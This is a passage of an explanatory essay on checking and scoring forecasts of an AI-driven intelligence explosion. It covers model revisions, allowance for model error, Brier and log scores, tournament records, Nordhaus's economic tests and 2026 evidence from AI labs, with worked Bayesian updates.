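The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for pointing out mistakes. Correcting the problems they found, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version of the model. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project also withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Before the critique appeared, Lifland had already prepared an update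 that treated the 10% as uncertain.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has no RE-Bench component and starts its simulation in 2012, which makes it easier to compare with the past. It keeps the accelerating curve. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old model did with that curve. AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows:

- **New estimates of various inputs:** about 1 year
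- **A smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder:** about 2 years
- **Slower projected growth in computing power and staff:** about 1 year
- **Including the computing power that experiments need:** about 1 year

Changes to the model moved the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The forecast depends heavily on the form of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced it with an exponential and left his other inputs alone, the forecast date for full coding automation moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time from recent data, the date was 2030.

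### The chance that the model is wrong

Even after all these checks, a model's probability is conditional on the model being sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability of an event X as

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the probability of a singularity at 2%. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and would put the probability at 30% if it were. The forecaster's overall probability is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

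| Model's probability | Total with the same 20% and 30% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 78% |

Allowing for a possible flaw in a model raises an estimate of 0.1%, even if the flaw is as likely to have made the estimate too high as too low. The true probability can be only slightly lower than 0.1%, but it could be much higher. For the same reason, allowing for flaws lowers very high estimates.

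Ord and his co-authors estimate the chance of a flaw by considering theory, model and calculation separately. Lord Kelvin used a flawed theory to estimate the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the explosion was about twice as large as their highest prediction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two programs used different units, which made the calculations wrong. If a singularity model has a 95% chance of using an adequate theory, an 85% chance of applying it adequately and a 99% chance of correct calculations, it has about an 80% chance of being sound.

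The 30% is harder to justify, since we can't derive it from the model. Using 5% instead gives a total of 2.6%, and using 60% gives 13.6%. The adjustment therefore shows that 2% is too precise, but it can't give an equally precise figure to replace it.

A second model can reduce the problem if its possible flaws are independent of the first's. If it also gives 2% and has a 20% chance of being flawed, the probability that both are flawed is only 4%. Using 2% unless both are flawed lowers the total to about 3.1%. The second model doesn't help in this way if it shares a mistaken assumption with the first.

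Lifland makes a similar adjustment to dates. In December 2025, for his own forecast, he moved the model's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He had also chosen a later date than the earlier model gave, and by December 2025 he thought he had been right to do so.

### Checks for different kinds of model

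How much these checks can establish depends on the kind of model. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) informally rated methods for estimating the probability of global catastrophes in their survey *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The table combines some of their ratings with the checks that suit each method.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Useful check | What the check leaves open |
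|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models, including chains of steps | Low | Low | Compare the product with a direct estimate | Whether the inputs are right |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Look for causes that several branches share | Whether a branch is missing |
| Bayes nets | High to medium | High | Change the starting probabilities and the links | Whether the variables are the right ones |
| Large existing models adapted to extreme events | High | High | Try extreme inputs and other equations | Whether the equations hold in extreme conditions |
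| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Ask the same question in different forms | Whether anyone knows the answer |

A model with correct arithmetic can still be almost uninformative. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. The teams' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the historical data differently.

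The high ratings for large adapted models apply to methods such as using climate models to study extreme warming. Scientists can first test those models on ordinary weather and climate. Simulations of automated AI research are about as complicated, but no fully automated AI laboratory has ever existed to test them on. All the estimates of AI risk in the survey depended at least partly on someone's opinion. Beard and his co-authors recommend collecting such opinions in a more structured way, with experts explaining their reasons and revising their answers after discussion.

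## Testing forecasts against events

If a model gives a singularity a 10% chance of occurring by 2100, neither outcome can refute that forecast, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen but sometimes do. Researchers can score the forecast once the outcome is known. Long before then, they can test the model on events that come sooner and more often.

### Two ways to score a probability

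The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better for both scores.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
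|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 0.00 | 13.8 | 0.00 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance and states a probability of q. The expected Brier score is

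0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²

which is lowest when q is 0.3. Without the squares, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when q is zero, so the rule would reward the forecaster for pretending that the event was impossible.

The two scores differ most on unlikely events. If a singularity happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who said 1% from one who said one in a million, although only the first gave anyone much reason to prepare. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

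### What one outcome can show

If no singularity occurs by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance will score better than one who gave it 10%. But the first gave the actual outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should then give the first a 52% chance of having had the better model. If a singularity does occur, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster.

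Calibration is measured across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, and anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. If 25 happen, the forecaster is badly calibrated. A single event has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%, so it can't show whether a 10% forecast was well calibrated.

Modellers usually score a model's near-term predictions instead. A simulation that gives a probability for 2100 also implies figures for next year's spending, benchmark scores and research speed. Backtesting gives immediate results. Modellers run the model only on data up to some past date and compare its predictions with what happened next, as Roodman did with world output. However, they already know the history and may have chosen equations that fit it. Publishing predictions in advance avoids this problem.

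Even a published prediction tests only the parts of the model that affect that prediction. The 1960 population formula worked for three decades and then failed. Similarly, two simulations can make identical predictions for every year before full automation, even if r is 0.6 after full automation in one and 2.4 in the other.

### The record of AI forecasts

Early forecasts of AI were hard to score. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust such dates, but the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, every earlier date will have been wrong, including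 any that came from a sound method and a wide distribution.

A list of hits and misses has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the following year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With that record, a forecaster who gave each forecast a 50% chance would be well calibrated, while one who gave each 90% would be badly overconfident.

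The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity collected probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The AI results include scores on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, general knowledge, and questions about long texts) and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

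| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average logarithmic score | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because all four came from the same improvement in language models. Counted as one result of typical strength, they are less than 3 times as likely under the experts' probabilities.

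The forecasters overestimated carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was substantially more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

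The success of those rules is little evidence against a future singularity. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even if a singularity were coming, a rule that always predicts no change would have an excellent record until explosive growth began.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100. Short-term accuracy might still carry over to long-term forecasts. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the groups in the tournament differed so little in accuracy that any relationship would be hard to detect. For now, though, short-term accuracy can't settle the dispute. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial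 general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario gives graders more to check than a single date does. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the first year of its AI 2027 scenario with reality. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each quantitative result as a pace. A quantity that takes twelve months to change as much as the scenario expected in six has a pace of 0.5.

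Overall progress came out at about 65% of the predicted pace. Results for individual measures varied widely:

- **Programming benchmark:** the scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
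- **Time horizons:** the pace was 1.04 compared with a central run of the original model, but 0.66 compared with the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected, so the graders averaged the categories instead of the individual predictions. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

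One low grade resulted from a wrong starting estimate. The scenario, published in April 2025, overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The measured pace was therefore very slow even though AI had improved.

The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 to adjust for the pace of progress gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

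This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, but fast and slow models differ mainly on whether it will. AI contributes little to research in the scenario's first year, so someone who expects no intelligence explosion could have predicted much the same events. The authors also graded their own predictions. The qualitative ones, most of which they considered on pace, were often loosely worded, and the authors admitted that one passage described things that were already true when they wrote it.

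Setting the conditions for each verdict in advance limits a grader's freedom. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027, by stating what evidence would reverse each verdict. The scorecard rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

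In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and looked for signs of one in American economic statistics. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Since the economy can produce more of this capital but not more workers, growth accelerates. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth stays ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years.

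The model implies six things that statisticians could observe. The table's last column gives the July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which covers three of the six.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative, it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
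| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive | One strong, two mild |
| Hidden progress in computing shows up as productivity in other industries | Negative | Not tracked |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests were positive, but both put the singularity far in the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which gives a date around 2100. The test based on information capital put the date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near".

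His dates are less reliable than his verdicts because he extended the trends in a straight line, but capital's share would rise faster than before if AI were starting to replace labour quickly.

The Stanford researchers also doubt one of his negative results, the one for the ratio of capital to output. They left this ratio out of their own indicators because it might fall during explosive growth, if each machine produced ever more. They count an indicator as mild evidence of a transformation if it is above the 80th percentile of a simulation based on data up to 2019, and as strong evidence if it is above the 95th. Of their 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six do not point either way. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 should pass the 80th percentile, and six did, but the researchers see no decisive evidence overall.

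That excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because several indicators measure overlapping kinds of capital and the simulation is centred on each indicator's level in 2010, so a trend that continued after that date can count as strong evidence. Both strong ratings are for shares that were already rising before modern AI. The more direct signs, growth in output and productivity, were still in their normal range. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic reading of the 2025 productivity figures, but five months later the tracker showed no break from recent levels. Newer data have therefore strengthened the evidence on the tests that Nordhaus already considered positive, but have not reversed the most important negative result.

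These tests could also miss the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The feedback in his model comes from accumulating capital, whereas in Forethought's simulation it comes from faster research. AI research could speed up greatly inside a few companies before the change appeared in national statistics.

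### Evidence from AI developers in 2026

Data from AI developers can reveal such a speed-up earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the share of tasks AI agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

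The earlier formula for partial automation gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would have risen from 1/(1 − 0.23), or 1.3, to 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.9. The real effect is probably smaller because AI's success rate varies by type of work, and slow tasks can hold up fast ones. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

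OpenAI's data also make it hard to separate the effects of agents and computing power. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an eWeek article about OpenAI's earlier figures, reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that available computing power had also grown substantially.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. On 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for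 faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in progress, without making progress faster. The October statement is more useful for a model of an intelligence explosion because it concerns the change in pace.

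Epoch AI's capability index can be used to compare models from different companies. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind the leaders. In its brief of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals about four months of progress. However, new models arrive at irregular intervals, and one jump can't establish a faster trend.

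*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a formal test for such data. The test estimates how steeply the rate of improvement rises with ability, on logarithmic scales. This slope corresponds to the exponent φ, so a value reliably above 1 would indicate growth towards a finite-time singularity, unless a physical limit intervenes.

The test needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If an index rises from 100 to 200 while its yearly gain rises from 10 to 25, the slope is ln(2.5)/ln(2), or 1.32. Subtracting 50 from every score leaves the yearly gains unchanged, but the index then rises from 50 to 150 and the slope becomes ln(2.5)/ln(3), or 0.83. The zero of a benchmark index is a convention, so the choice of zero alone can put the slope above or below the threshold.

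### A worked update

Bayes' theorem shows how much this evidence should move a forecaster who is undecided between two models. In the fast model, AI has already made progress much faster by late 2026. In the slow model, AI helps researchers, but progress stays close to its old rate. Suppose the forecaster starts with 30% on the fast model and 70% on the slow one, and judges the evidence as follows. The probabilities are invented, and those in each row take the rows above into account.

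| Evidence | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents double their success rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| A new Epoch record is ahead of trend | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.40 |
| DeepMind reports no significant speed-up | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| All three | 0.144 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

The starting odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, so the probability of the fast model rises from 30% to 34%.

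The doubling at OpenAI is the most striking of the three results, but it hardly affects the probability because both models predict better agents. The DeepMind report affects it more. If the forecaster trusts that report less after Kavukcuoglu's later remark and changes its ratio to 0.7, the final probability is 49%.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled would raise the probability. But the forecaster can't simply multiply by another large ratio, because the estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the same capability index, and an Anthropic model also set the new record.

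### Testing the revisions

Researchers can also test forecasts before any outcome is known by looking at how they change. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, someone at 20% might see a one-in-three chance of rising to 40% and a two-in-three chance of falling to 10%, which average to 20%. A forecaster who expected to be at 30% on average next month should already be at 30%.

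Nobody using the same information as the forecaster should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news, while repeated large swings back and forth suggest overreaction.

The size of the swings has an exact average. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes from then until the answer is known should add up, on average, to

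p(1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 50% and learns the answer in one step, the forecast changes by 0.5, and the square of that change is 0.25. If the forecaster learns the answer gradually, the squared changes still add up to 0.25 on average. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the average total is 0.16. Moving from 20% to 60% and back twice gives a total of 0.64, which is four times that average. A coherent forecaster has at most a one-in-four chance of reaching a total that high.

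The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can drift predictably for good reasons. Someone who always gives an event a 7% chance of happening in the next year has a median date about ten years away. Each year without the event moves that date a year later, although the forecaster's opinion has not changed.

The dates in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the 2026 run is weak evidence that the forecasters underreacted to new information. In December 2025, Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates, and his later move back towards them is another hint of underreaction.

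Lifland's forecasts allow a rough check for overreaction. His original model gave full coding automation about a 55% chance by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave 30%. His percentiles of August 2026 imply about 20%. In November he considered a harder milestone likely in 2027, so 60% is a reasonable guess for full coding automation. The squared changes in these probabilities add up to 0.23, close to the total of 0.25 that a coherent forecaster starting at 55% should average by the time the question resolves.

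The question has a year left to run, and from 60% the remaining changes should add another 0.24 on average. That would bring the total to nearly twice the expected figure, which is at most a mild sign of overreaction. The first two figures are also a model's output rather than Lifland's overall judgement, and the fall from 55% to 30% came largely from correcting mistakes in the model, not from news about AI.
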